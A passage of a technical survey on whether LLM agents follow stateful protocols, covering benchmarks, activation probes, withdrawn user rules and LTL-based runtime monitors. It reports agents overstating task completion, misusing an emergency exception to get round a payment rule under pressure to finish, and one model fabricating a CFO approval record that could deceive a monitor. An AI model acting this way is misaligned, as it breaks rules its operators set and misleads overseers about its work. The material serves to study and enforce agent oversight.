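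This is a problem for protocols, which consist of conditions. The booking rule in the prompt is also a prohibition ("Make no change to a booking until…"), the form that Claude Sonnet 5 followed least. But the comparison used only one sentence per form and one rather pointless-looking comment, and the rule it tested doesn't depend on what happened earlier. Agents may follow a rule about a customer's identity more reliably. A developer could try rewriting the condition as an order, such as "Before every change, check that the customer has confirmed it", although Tsuchida and colleagues did not test this.

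Other features of the file seem to matter less. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), Tsuchida and colleagues varied the size of the file, the position of the rule, the number of files, and whether another instruction contradicted the rule. They found that none of these changed how often agents complied. Those results may not carry over to long conversations, where the rule and the action can be much further apart.

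### Operating procedures from business

Companies often call their written protocols standard operating procedures, or SOPs. Three benchmarks test agents on them: Amazon's SOP-Bench, whose newest version is by Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2026); the similarly named SOPBench by Li, Huang and colleagues (2025); and Unfinished-Bench by Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026). A high score means something different on each.

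| Benchmark | An agent passes if | Type of score |
|---|---|---|
| SOP-Bench | its final answer is correct | outcome |
| SOPBench | it made every required check, broke no rule and left the database in the right state | outcome and conformance |
| Unfinished-Bench | it left alone an item that the rule protects | conformance |

#### SOP-Bench

Experts in 12 fields, including patient intake, aircraft inspection and the shipping of dangerous goods, wrote the procedures for SOP-Bench. For each of the 2,411 cases, the agent receives a procedure and tools that return recorded results, and has to produce the final decision.

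The best of the 11 models, Claude 4 Opus, got 72.4% right on average. The best score on each procedure ranged from 100% for patient intake to 58% for video annotation and for background checks on business customers. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but the newer models in the test did not always score higher. Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, got 68.3% with the same agent software.

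Claude 4 Opus reported completing at least 99% of the cases in every procedure. But only 27% of its answers were right in the procedure for flagging harmful content, where the agent has to work out thresholds and criteria from ambiguous text. An agent's report that it has finished is therefore poor evidence that it followed the procedure. The score can't establish this either, because it measures only the outcome.

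#### SOPBench

SOPBench is more informative about conformance. Li and colleagues wrote the rules for seven customer service domains both as prose for the agent and as code that checks what the agent does. Before booking a driving test, for example, the agent must check the customer's age, eligibility and chosen time. The agent should act in test cases where all the conditions hold and refuse in those where at least one fails.

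An agent could often guess correctly that a customer is old enough. In *AgentOrca* (2025), an earlier version of the benchmark, the software keeps a lucky guess from passing by comparing the agent's tool calls with a graph of the checks that must come before each action. Agents typically fail by skipping checks, acting too early, or refusing wrongly. Among the 18 models in the 2025 tests, o4-mini-high did best, and many otherwise strong models passed only 30% to 50% of the cases.

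Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Then Page*, report newer scores and test whether better wording raises them. The official prose leaves out some of the structure in the code, such as the order in which to try alternatives and the difference between what must be true and how to check it. The researchers restored this structure in a version that has one procedure for each customer request, with every rule next to the tool that checks it and an instruction to refuse if a required condition fails. They wrote both versions as ordinary prose and as text that looks like program code. The table shows the share of 125 banking cases that each of two models passed.

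| Version of the rules | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| official content, prose | 70.4% | 65.6% |
| official content, code format | 84.8% | 52.8% |
| reorganised content, prose | 88.0% | 68.0% |
| reorganised content, code format | 86.4% | 68.8% |

Either change alone helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and combining them gave no further improvement. The code format made the older and much smaller Qwen model perform worse. Better organisation seems to have mattered more than the additional information, because adding the instructions for each check to the end of the official text raised DeepSeek's score only to 76.8%, an increase that could be due to chance.

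Almost all the improvement came from refusals. With the reorganised rules in code format, DeepSeek refused 93.0% of the requests it should have refused, up from 68.6%, while its success on permitted requests hardly changed. Unclear rules had mostly made the model act when it should not have. However, two of the six models in the study gained nothing from the reorganised rules. One of them, Qwen3.7-Plus, already passed 85.6% of the banking cases with the official prose.

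DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 88.2% of 819 cases across all seven domains with the reorganised rules in its prompt and no other help. This is a large improvement on the scores from 2025, but the model still failed about one case in eight, even though the tasks were short and needed only a few tool calls.

#### When the rule and the task conflict

In SOPBench, an agent can finish its task by refusing a forbidden request, but refusal alone is not enough in Unfinished-Bench. A user assigns a routine job and leaves, and a rule prevents the agent from finishing all of it. For example, the agent may be asked to release a batch of payments, one of which lacks a required signature. The agent should do the permitted part, stop and report back. Software determines whether the agent broke the rule by checking whether the protected item changed.

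Lee and colleagues built 97 such scenarios in 7 fictional organisations and tested 12 open-weight models in 13,968 runs. In one version, the user states the rule in the request. In another, the rule is in an internal document that the request refers to, and the agent must use its tools to find out which items the rule covers. They also ran each task with and without persistence. With persistence, the prompt told the agent to finish the job, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

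| Where the rule appears | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| in the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| in an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The averages combine two very different groups of models. Without persistence, six models broke the documented rules in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six did so in 0.5% to 6.2%. With persistence, the rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. The benchmark included no proprietary models, so these figures don't describe the best current agents.

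With persistence, 98.3% of the violations of documented rules came after the text of the rule had appeared on the agent's screen, so missing the rule can't explain most of them. The models may give more weight to a user's request than to a document they come across while working. Some of the difference may also arise because a user who states the rule names the items it covers, while an agent working from the document has to recognise when the rule applies from what its tools show.

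Wording unrelated to the rule also affected whether the agent followed it. About half of the extra violations under persistence happened before the software had sent the agent back to work. Until then, the only difference from runs without persistence was the instructions to finish the job, including "don't stop until it's fully done". None of these instructions mentioned the rule or permitted the agent to break it. They made finishing more important, and the prompt didn't specify which instruction took priority.

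Agents most often got around a rule by misusing an exception. Many of the tools had an emergency option, and the document explained when staff could use it. In 52 of the 178 violations examined closely, the agent used this option after the normal route was blocked. One agent noted that the option was for payments the bank had returned, then used it for a payment that lacked a signature.

A few agents invented the missing event. Muse Glimmer 30B falsely recorded that the chief financial officer had approved a regulatory filing by email, then submitted the filing. The false record would also deceive an external monitor that accepted the agent's own notes as proof of approval.

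### Writing the booking protocol for a model

The evidence is strongest for naming the states, because both ChatGPT-5 and Phi4 did better when Jin gave each state its own step. The success of the reorganised SOPBench rules also supports this, since they put everything relevant to a decision in one place.

Models had trouble with many similar transitions in the automaton puzzles, and there is some other evidence for limiting the choices in each state. On the video annotation procedure in SOP-Bench, Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded in 20.8% of cases when it had 26 tools, 20 of them unnecessary, and in 37% when it had only the six it needed. In *Beyond IVR*, customer service agents followed policies much better when their software explicitly modelled the policy and changed the prompt during the conversation. With this software, GPT-4o-mini could outperform stronger models that worked from one fixed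 prompt.

The case for explicit defaults depends more on reasoning than on experiments. If the prompt doesn't specify what to do after "yes" or an error message, the model has to guess. But the capitals in Jin's most detailed prompt show that a default can do harm if it doesn't also define the events. A version of the booking protocol that follows all three suggestions could look like this:

> Start in UNCHECKED and keep track of your current state.
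> UNCHECKED: Make no changes. When the identity check passes, go to CHECKED.
> CHECKED: Make no changes. Describe one change and ask for a yes. When the customer agrees to it, go to CONFIRMED.
> CONFIRMED: Make that one change, then go to CHECKED. If the customer sends anything other than another yes before you make it, go to CHECKED.
> In all other cases, stay in the current state.
> Any clear agreement counts as a yes, in any spelling, unless it comes with a condition or a question. If you are unsure, ask again.
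> These rules take priority over finishing the customer's request.

No one seems to have tested this version against the original two sentences. It still doesn't say whether a failed request uses up the approval, but the developer could add a line to settle that. Developers should repeat the comparison whenever the model changes, using enough conversations to detect rare failures.

Some rules are better kept out of the prompt. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) recommends instructions that let a developer check from the agent's results whether it followed them, and tentatively suggests that rules about how the agent should work be built into the software. For the booking protocol, the booking system could reject any change without a recorded confirmation.

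## Knowing the state and acting on it

Better wording can't help a model that knows a rule and breaks it anyway. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) measured how often this happens. Seven models wrote research proposals from briefs with five to eight fixed constraints, while a simulated user kept asking for more novelty or a stronger design. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question could not influence the proposal.

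The models restated the constraints with about 97% accuracy, but their final proposals often didn't follow them fully. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of runs in which a model restated the constraints correctly but failed to meet them all ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. Most of these proposals stretched a constraint rather than plainly breaking it. A different judge gave much higher failure rates. Human raters found a violation in 37% of the proposals they read from these conversations, compared with 8% of those written in a single turn.

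The brief stayed in the context throughout, so this experiment is about knowing a rule, not tracking a changing state. Researchers have examined models' internal workings to find out whether models also know the state but fail to act on it.

### Probes and interventions

Each layer of a transformer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a fact from these numbers, such as whether the customer has passed the identity check. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If the probe is also accurate on new conversations, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form.

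A model may represent the protocol's current state internally and still not use it. Researchers test this with causal interventions. They change some activations, or hide part of the text from later layers, and check whether the model's output changes.

### What a model knows just before it acts

In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) applied both methods to eight open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used two collections of dialogues, MultiWOZ and SGD, in which customers look for things like hotels and restaurants. The model has to turn the conversation into a database query made of slots and values, such as the slot "area" with the value "north".

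Just before the model wrote its query, probes identified fairly well which slots the customer had restricted, with F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.81. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed slots and false detections. The probes were much worse at identifying the exact values, as the table shows.

| Where the probe reads the value | Accuracy across the eight models |
|---|---|
| where the customer stated it | 0.961–0.993 |
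| just before the query, three turns later | 0.182–0.313 |
| just after the researchers supply the slot's name | 0.618–0.942 |

The models seem to keep an outline of the request and look up each value when they need it. A booking agent that works this way might register that the customer has confirmed something, then have to search the conversation for what that was and whether it still applies.

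This search is difficult because a transformer can't revise the activations of earlier text, so the old information remains after an update. When a customer changed a value, probes recovered the old value where the customer had first stated it (87% to 90% accuracy) and the new one where it appeared later (89% to 94%), compared with 50% for guessing. Just before the query, probes identified which of the two values was current with only 51% to 59% accuracy on dialogues built for this test.

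Dokme and Heck describe this process as "append, select, deploy". New information joins the old without erasing it (append). The model has to identify which information applies now (select) and then act on it (deploy). In the booking protocol, a customer's yes remains in the context after a later message has cancelled it. The agent has to select the later message and then act on it by not making the change.

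#### How much influence an old value keeps

The researchers built pairs of dialogues that differed only in a closing remark, which either left the first value in force or replaced it. Hiding the first value lowered its log-probability relative to the alternative by 14.7 on average when it was still in force, and by 6.3 when it had been replaced. Some drop is expected in both cases, since a model is less likely to produce a value it can't see. The difference between the two drops means that the models take the update into account.

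This advantage for the new value fades. Right after an update, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, half depended on both about equally and half depended more on the old one. By then the models may have been relying on later repetitions of the new value, which the researchers did not hide.

Old values also caused errors. When a model put an outdated value in a query, hiding the old mention corrected 17 of 28 queries for Qwen2.5-7B and 47 of 121 for Llama-3.1-8B. Hiding unrelated text corrected only 7% to 11%.

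### Correcting the action directly

Models also left constraints out of their queries. Dokme and Heck sorted these omissions by probable cause. In a "structure" failure, the probe finds no sign that the slot is active. In a "binding" failure, the slot is active but the model prefers the wrong value. In a "deployment" failure, the slot is active and the model doesn't prefer a wrong value, but the query still omits the constraint.

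Of 687 omissions by Qwen2.5-7B, 230 were structure failures, 197 were deployment failures, 38 were binding failures, and the rest were unclear. When the researchers added the missing slot's name to the query and let the model fill in the value, this repaired 93% of the deployment failures, 48% of the structure failures and 13% of the binding failures. Repair rates for Llama-3.1-8B were lower but followed the same order. Some agreement between the failure types and the repair rates was likely, because the researchers also supplied the slot's name when they classified the failures. Still, the large differences suggest that failures to act need a different remedy from failures to track.

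They used this finding to build a controller that edits the model's query before the database receives it:

1. The model writes its query as usual.
2. A probe estimates which slots are active. The controller proposes adding any missing slot with a probability above 0.7 and deleting any slot with a probability below 0.5.
3. Fixed rules search the customer's messages for the latest value of each added slot, and block a deletion if the customer's words still support the constraint.
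4. If the edited query is invalid, the controller keeps the original.

The table gives averages for five models on 1,000 simulated customers each.

| Method | Exactly correct queries | Task success | Correct queries left intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| model alone | 0.318 | 0.272 | 1.000 |
| model first writes out the full state, with ten examples in the prompt | 0.393 | 0.363 | 0.523 |
| separately trained state tracker | 0.549 | 0.372 | 0.654 |
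| controller | 0.621 | 0.371 | 0.965 |
| query built from the true state | 0.983 | 0.423 | – |

The controller nearly doubled the share of exactly correct queries. Having the model write out the full state also helped overall, but it made almost half of the otherwise correct queries wrong. Even with nearly perfect queries, only 42% of conversations succeeded, so most of the remaining failures had other causes.

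The controller restored 83% of the constraints lost in deployment failures but only 13% of those lost in binding failures. It also needs access to the model's activations, which companies don't get when they use a proprietary model through its provider.

### What a readable state proves

Being able to read the state with a probe doesn't prove that the model uses it. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested this on small recurrent networks that learned by trial and error to steer a finite automaton into an accepting state. Each network saw every event but never the state. It chose about half of the events, and the rest were random. Because Allchin knew the automaton, he or she could calculate the best achievable success rate and compare the network's rate with it.

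In one task, a probe could read the state well, but the network reached only 41% of the best achievable success rate. In another, based on the checksum in product barcodes, the network also did badly, and the probe did no better than guessing. Success rates alone can't distinguish these failures, although the first network needs to improve at choosing actions and the second at learning the state.

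In a third task, Allchin altered the activations as if the automaton were in a different state. Across five training runs, the network switched to the action that suited the new state in 4% to 47% of cases. Random alterations of the same size produced that switch in 4% to 7% of cases, and in two of the five runs the targeted alterations did no better. Some of the networks apparently made little use of the state, even though it was readable.

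A failed probe is equally weak evidence that the information is missing. When Dokme and Heck's probes picked the wrong value as current, the three models with 24, 70 and 72 billion parameters still chose correctly 76% to 82% of the time. Probe accuracy also depends on where researchers look. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), probes applied before the model reasoned were 100% accurate at detecting whether an agent had a key and whether a door was open, but probes applied afterwards were only about 89% accurate. The paper also gives three examples in which the model correctly wrote that a direction was blocked and then moved that way.

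Probes can also learn the wrong feature. Suppose a developer trains a probe to detect a valid confirmation, using conversations in which almost every yes is still valid. The probe could score well just by detecting that the customer said yes at some point. To rule this out, the developer would have to test it on conversations in which the yes is no longer valid.

Some researchers ask the model questions instead of reading its activations. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) compared agents' actions with their answers to separate questions about the same situation. In every strong system tested, including a reasoning model, failing to act on correct answers caused more errors than anything else. These failures had several causes, including a failure to combine facts. Similarly, a booking agent could answer correctly that the customer said yes and has since sent another message, but not conclude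 that the yes has lapsed, in which case it knows the relevant facts but not the protocol state.

*STOCKTAKE* (2026) adds that we can blame an agent's actions only after comparing them with the best decisions possible on the same information. Otherwise, we might blame the agent for not acting on something it had no way to know. This comparison is easy for a protocol because the automaton determines the allowed actions from the same events the agent saw.

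### When the user withdraws a rule

The rules of the booking protocol never change, but users often change their instructions during a conversation. The set of rules in force then becomes part of the protocol state. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) studied this with formatting rules that software can check exactly, such as an 80-word limit or a requirement to write in capitals. A scripted user added, amended and withdrew rules over four to eight turns, with at most three in force at once.

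The researchers measured the share of current rules that each reply followed. They also measured relapse, the share of withdrawn or replaced rules that a reply still followed. They left out rules that replies often satisfy by accident, such as avoiding the word "very".

Llama-3.1-8B followed 88.7% of the current rules at the first turn but 65.3% at the eighth. Relapse stayed between about 9% and 13% at every turn after a change, so it did not grow as the conversation got longer.

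Asking the model to write down the current and withdrawn rules before each reply lowered its average adherence from 79% to 59%, raised relapse from 11% to 16%, and reduced the share of conversations without an error from 28% to 9%. The written state was exactly right only 0.3% of the time, and its list of withdrawn rules was always empty. A chain of thought can serve as memory only if the model writes the state correctly.

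#### Training a model to keep its own list

Varshney and Yadav then trained the model to write the correct state and reply accordingly. They used the model's own output, keeping only turns in which the state was correct and the reply obeyed every current rule and no withdrawn one. The table shows results on new conversations, which included six kinds of rule not seen in training.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Current rules obeyed | Withdrawn rules still obeyed |
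|---|---|---|
| untrained | 79.9% | 13.0% |
| trained on rules in single messages | 84.7% | 16.4% |
| trained to write and use the state | 85.3% | 24.6% |
| same, with preference training | 83.4% | 9.4% |

The training improved adherence to current rules but nearly doubled relapse. With familiar kinds of rule, the trained model wrote exactly the right state in 92% of turns, but its relapse rate was still 26%, up from 11% before training. Errors in 8% of the written states can hardly explain that many relapses, so the model must often have recorded that a rule was withdrawn and then obeyed the rule anyway. With unfamiliar rules, only about half of the written states were exactly right, so errors in tracking the state probably explain more of the relapse there.

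A likely reason is that the model learned only from good replies. It saw many examples of obeying a rule, but none in which obeying a withdrawn rule was marked as a mistake. The researchers therefore added preference training, in which the model sees two replies to the same conversation and learns to favour the better one. In about 70% of the 931 pairs, the worse reply obeyed a withdrawn rule. This short final stage made the model better at acting on the state, reducing relapse from 24.6% to 9.4%, but hardly changed the accuracy of the written state.

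The results depended heavily on the choice of examples. When every pair concerned a current rule, relapse rose to 28.4%. The results also varied by model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first stage of training did not increase relapse, but preference training still reduced it from 22.0% to 14.4%. Training also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a general test of following instructions from 72.5% to 66.0%.

#### Giving the model a list

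Varshney and Yadav also used software with access to the true state to list rules in the untrained model's prompt at every turn. When the list contained only the current rules, the model followed 87.7% of them, and its relapse rate was 14.8%, close to the original 13.0%. When the list also included the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, the relapse rate rose to 38.0%. The researchers suggest that mentioning a rule, even to cancel it, makes a model of this size more likely to follow it.

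Zhu (2026) found in *Dead text or binding clause?* that such a mention can also help. In this experiment, a user asks for a Python program with several extra helper functions, then withdraws the request for one of them. Qwen3-8B still included the withdrawn function in 1.1% of programs when the user had asked for two extra functions, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. Sometimes it wrote the function right next to a comment that it had removed it.

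Zhu compared several remedies in a separate test:

| What the model received | Programs with the withdrawn function |
|---|---|
| the conversation only | 13.5% |
| plus an irrelevant sentence | 14.0% |
| plus a sentence noting the withdrawal | 8.7% |
| plus a sentence giving a positive replacement for the rule | 4.7% |
| a single new prompt with only the current rules | 0% |

The last row comes from Zhu's software, ReBIND, which records every rule and withdrawal and compiles the rules still in force into one prompt. With that prompt, the model never included the withdrawn function in 378 programs, but 6% of its replies had unusable formatting, compared with 0.2% in the plain conversation.

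The two studies may have reached different conclusions about mentioning withdrawn rules because Zhu added one sentence to a single request, while Varshney and Yadav repeated a whole list at every turn. The models and tasks also differed. Both results still support telling the model only what applies now. For a booking agent, that would mean a reminder such as "No change is currently approved" instead of a history of lapsed confirmations, although neither study tested such permissions.

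### Do larger models have the same problem?

Most of the evidence so far comes from models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and size makes a large difference even within that range. Dokme and Heck wrote pairs of dialogues that mentioned the same two values but differed in which one was current. Llama-3.1-70B identified the current value in both dialogues for 72% of the pairs, but Qwen2.5-7B did so for only 3%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the smaller model seems to have mostly ignored the update. Zhu found no relapses in 600 programs by Qwen3-Max and 594 by Kimi K2.7 Code, although those results are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%. The relapse rates of 8-billion-parameter models are therefore weak evidence of how often a frontier model would obey a withdrawn rule.

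Frontier models can still have trouble when a conversation changes direction. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) turned single questions into conversations in which the user revises details or switches to a related task. Revisions barely affected GPT-5.5, whose accuracy fell from 99% to 97% on maths problems and from 80% to 77% on database queries. With two task switches, its accuracy fell to 87.5% on maths problems and 65% on database queries.

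To separate tracking the request from acting on it, Tack and colleagues restated the user's complete current request at every turn, so GPT-5.5 didn't have to work it out. After task switches, this raised accuracy on database queries from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the same questions came in a single message. The five-point gap could be due to chance, since there were only 100 questions, but GPT-5.5 scored below 80% in every type of conversation they tried. Some of the remaining errors probably occurred because older, conflicting text was still in the context when GPT-5.5 acted on the request.

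*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested what happens when a user suggests a change and then rejects it, which should leave the task as it was. The eight models averaged 55.4% without interruption, 51.0% after two neutral clarifications and 47.4% after a rejected suggestion. More than half of the drop therefore came from the extra discussion alone. Still, in 60% of the new errors after a rejection, the answer contained the rejected content.

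Recent models differed in how much a rejected suggestion affected them. GPT-5.6 Luna's average score across the four kinds of task fell from 63.5% to 54.3% after a rejected suggestion, but only to 61.4% after neutral clarifications. Claude Sonnet 5's average fell from 61.5% to 58.6% after a rejected suggestion and to 54.2% after neutral clarifications, so it did not seem especially vulnerable to rejected suggestions. A developer can't assume that a newer model ignores a cancelled request, but can test whether it does with conversations like these.

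Keeping an explicit record outside the conversation helps only partly. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a system that updates the list of active requirements before the model answers raised the average score on such tasks from 0.367 to 0.467. A similar record would track the state for a booking agent, but would not stop the agent from making a change without a valid confirmation.

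## Turning a rule into a monitor

An external monitor computes the protocol state and allows or blocks each tool call accordingly, so enforcement doesn't depend on whether the agent acts on the information it has. But the developer has to write the rule in a form that software can run. For the booking protocol, the developer can draw the automaton by hand. For longer sets of rules, developers often write formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) and use a program to derive the monitor from them.

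### A language for the order of events

An LTL formula is true or false at each step of a trace. The simplest formulas are event names, such as w, which is true only at steps where the agent makes a change. Larger formulas combine these using "not", "and", "or", "if" and operators that refer to other steps.

| Operator | When it is true at a given step |
|---|---|
| always a (□) | a is true at this step and every later one |
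| eventually a (◇) | a is true at this step or some later one |
| a until b | b is true at this step or some later one, and a is true at every step before that |
| previously a | there is a step just before this one, and a was true there |
| once a | a is true at this step or was true at some earlier one |
| a since b | b is true at this step or was at some earlier one, and a has been true at every step after that, including this one |

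A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first step, so most rules begin with "always".

The formula "a until b" is stricter than "until" in everyday English because it requires b to happen. "(not w) until v" is therefore false for a conversation in which the customer asks a question and leaves without an identity check, even though the agent did nothing wrong. Permission rules usually need "weak until", which is also true if b never happens and a stays true to the end.

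### The booking protocol as a formula

The booking protocol takes one line:

> always: if w, then previously ((neither m nor w) since (y and once v))

The innermost part, "y and once v", is true when the customer says yes after passing the identity check. The "since" part then stays true until another message or change cancels that yes. "Previously" moves the test to the step before the change. Without it, the formula would forbid every change, because a change cancels the yes at the step where it happens.

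The table checks the formula on the trace in which the agent adds a suitcase without asking.

| Step | Event | once v | Valid yes (the "since" part) | Does the formula allow the event? | Automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v | true | false | yes | V |
| 2 | y | true | true | yes | C |
| 3 | w | true | false | yes, there was a valid yes at step 2 | V |
| 4 | m | true | false | yes | V |
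| 5 | w | true | false | no, there was no valid yes at step 4 | X |

In the trace y, v, w, the customer says yes before the identity check. The condition "y and once v" is false at every step, so the formula forbids the change, and the automaton also ends in X. If the developer leaves out "once v", the early yes counts, the identity check doesn't cancel it, and the formula wrongly allows the change.

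Putting "once v" in the wrong place causes the same mistake:

> always: if w, then (once v) and previously ((neither m nor w) since y)

This requires both events but not their order, so it also accepts y, v, w, even though it looks like a faithful translation of "the customer must have passed the check and said yes".

Developers can catch such errors by testing a formula on every short trace. With four possible events, there are only 340 traces of one to four steps. Ferrando (2026) used this method in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* to test a monitor for an agent that repairs computer systems. The agent may apply a fix only if someone approved it within the last six steps and the agent saved a checkpoint within the last three. The monitor gave the same results as an independently written program on all 1,554 traces of up to four steps, built from six kinds of event. Traces that short can't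 reach the six-step limit, so Ferrando tested the exact limits separately.

Ferrando also warns that such a limit counts only the events the monitor receives. If a developer filters out routine events to save work, an old approval will look more recent than it is.

### From the formula to a table

Software can update "once" and "since" using only their previous values and the new event:

> once v = v now, or once v at the last step
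>
> valid yes = (y now and once v), or (valid yes at the last step, and the new event is neither m nor w)

The monitor therefore needs to store just two true-or-false values. If both are false, the conversation is in state U. If only "once v" is true, it is in V, and if both are true, it is in C. The remaining combination, a valid yes without an identity check, is impossible. Adding a permanent violation state gives the four states of the hand-drawn automaton. A program can work out every transition in advance, so the monitor only looks up one table entry per event.

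Formulas with future operators also compile to finite automata, although the construction is more complicated. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard method. Its weakness is that the automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Even twenty independent rules with four states each could need 4²⁰ combined states, about a trillion.

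A developer can instead run twenty small automata side by side. This detects every breach of an individual rule but can miss conflicts between rules. If one rule requires a payment and another now forbids it, each automaton still reports that the agent can comply with its rule.

### Rewriting the rule after each event

Progression needs no table. After each event, software rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy:

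- An event name becomes "true" if that event just happened and "false" otherwise.
- "Always a" becomes "what remains of a, and always a".
- "Eventually a" becomes "what remains of a, or eventually a".
- "a weak until b" becomes "what remains of b, or (what remains of a, and a weak until b)".

Take the rule "no change until verified", written as "(not w) weak until v".

| New event | Rewritten rule | After simplifying |
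|---|---|---|
| m | false, or (true and the original rule) | the original rule |
| v | true, or (true and the original rule) | true |
| w | false, or (false and the original rule) | false |

If a rule requires an identity check before any change, an ordinary message leaves the rule unchanged. The identity check satisfies the rule, so the monitor can discard it. A change made before the check violates the rule permanently.

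The rewritten formula can also contain an unfinished obligation. Suppose every approved refund (r) must eventually be paid (p), written as "always (if r, then eventually p)". After an approval, the formula becomes "eventually p, and always (if r, then eventually p)". The added "eventually p" represents the payment the company still owes, and it disappears when the company pays.

Alamdari and colleagues chose progression for monitoring language models partly because a developer can read what remains of each rule. The monitor can report which rule the agent broke and which events led to the breach, and it can insert the remaining obligation into the model's prompt. Adding or removing a rule during a run doesn't require rebuilding anything.

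A monitor that only rewrites the rule after each event can miss a verdict. "Eventually p, and always not p" is impossible to satisfy, but rewriting never reduces it to "false" unless p happens. Alamdari and colleagues accept this because such cases are reportedly rare in practice. Winkler and colleagues avoid it by checking after each event whether any continuation could satisfy what remains of the rule. These checks make the verdict exact and detect violations as early as possible, but they took 62% of the monitor's running time on average.

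#### Comparing the two methods

Winkler and colleagues compared the methods on rules that software had extracted from records of real business processes. They used 3,637 pairs of a rule set and a trace, with a limit of 180 seconds per pair.

| Method | Pairs completed | Median time when successful |
|---|---|---|
| automaton, built with the tool Spot | 2,621 (72%) | 0.01 s |
| progression | 3,535 (97%) | 0.19 s |
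| both in parallel | 3,577 (98%) | 0.11 s |

The combined method starts with progression and switches to the automaton as soon as it is ready. When the automaton method ran out of time, it was almost always still building the automaton. These timeouts matter less for a customer service agent, because the company can build the automaton once, without a three-minute limit, and reuse it in every conversation.

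| | Automaton | Progression |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | can be impractical for large sets of rules | almost none |
| Memory | a fixed table and the current state | the remaining formula, which can grow |
| Work per event | one look-up | rewriting, plus a search for exact verdicts |
| Explanation of a breach | hard to trace to one rule if the automaton combines many | names the rule and what remained of it |
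| Adding a rule | rebuild the automaton, or run another beside it | add the formula |

The booking protocol has only four states, each with a clear meaning, so an automaton is the obvious choice. Progression works better for agents whose users add and withdraw rules during a conversation.

### Verdicts on an unfinished conversation

A monitor has to judge a conversation before it is over. Alamdari and colleagues use three verdicts. A rule is satisfied if it will hold however the trace continues, violated if no continuation can satisfy it, and undecided otherwise. Winkler and colleagues divide "undecided" in two, depending on whether the rule would hold if the trace ended now.

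| Rule | Trace so far | Three verdicts | Four verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| no change until verified | m | undecided | currently satisfied |
| no change until verified | m, v | satisfied | permanently satisfied |
| no change until verified | m, w | violated | permanently violated |
| booking protocol | v, y, w | undecided | currently satisfied |
| booking protocol | v, y, w, m, w | violated | permanently violated |
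| every refund eventually paid | r | undecided | currently violated |
| every refund eventually paid | r, p | undecided | currently satisfied |

The booking protocol never reaches "satisfied", because the agent could always make an unauthorised change later. The refund rule never reaches any final verdict, because a late payment can always arrive and the company can always approve another refund and fail to pay it. A monitor with three verdicts would report "undecided" on this rule forever, whereas one with four at least shows whether the company owes money now.

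Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's final verdicts are correct, provided that the labelling function makes no mistakes.

### What a monitor can enforce by blocking

The booking protocol is a safety rule, meaning that every violation happens at a definite point and nothing later can repair it. The refund rule is a liveness rule, meaning that every finite trace can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. Some rules combine the two. The strict version of "no change until verified" forbids changes before verification (safety) and requires that verification eventually happen (liveness).

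*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Fred Schneider's classic result that a monitor limited to watching a run and halting it can enforce only safety rules. Such a monitor has to decide from the events so far. Under a liveness rule, which requires something to happen eventually, those events never make compliance impossible, so the monitor must either halt a run that could still have complied or wait forever.

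Blocking therefore can't enforce the rule "every approved refund must eventually be paid". Refusing a tool call doesn't issue a payment, and halting the agent may prevent one. A monitor that could issue the payment itself would not have this limit, but a developer would have to program it to pay the right amount to the right account.

#### Adding a deadline

"Every approved refund must be paid within the next five events" is a safety rule, because it is definitely violated once five events pass without a payment. Li and colleagues' system, VIGIL, has a rule form for such deadlines. In principle, a monitor could let four other events pass and then refuse every tool call except the payment. The agent could still stop working and leave the refund unpaid, but it could not continue other work past the deadline.

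A monitor can prevent a missed deadline by blocking events only if it controls the events that count towards the deadline. It can't block a customer's messages or stop the clock, so if the deadline is five messages or two hours, it can only warn the agent in advance and report a breach.

Developers can also treat the end of the conversation as an event. "The agent may not close the case while a refund is unpaid" is a safety rule, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking the closure. Li and colleagues describe all of VIGIL's rules, including those that require a later response, as safety properties of finite traces. That description fits response rules only if the end of the run counts as an event, and VIGIL does check them only then.

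#### Blocked calls and completed changes

Most monitors for agents refuse individual calls instead of halting the run. A refused change must leave the protocol state as it was, because otherwise the monitor would move to X and reject every later change, including confirmed ones. Ferrando therefore distinguishes attempts from completed effects. The log keeps the refused attempt, but only a completed change uses up the confirmation. Resetting the monitor after each refusal would be a mistake, because it would also erase the identity check.

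Ferrando proves that blocking keeps all completed actions within a safety rule if four conditions hold:

1. Every action passes through the monitor.
2. The monitor checks and releases actions one at a time.
3. It rejects every action that would break the rule.
4. If the monitor rejects an action or fails to respond, the action stays blocked.

The second condition matters, for example, when an agent requests two changes in parallel after a single yes. If the software checks both requests before completing either, it finds the conversation in state C both times and allows both changes, even though the yes covers only one.

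### Rules about particular customers and amounts

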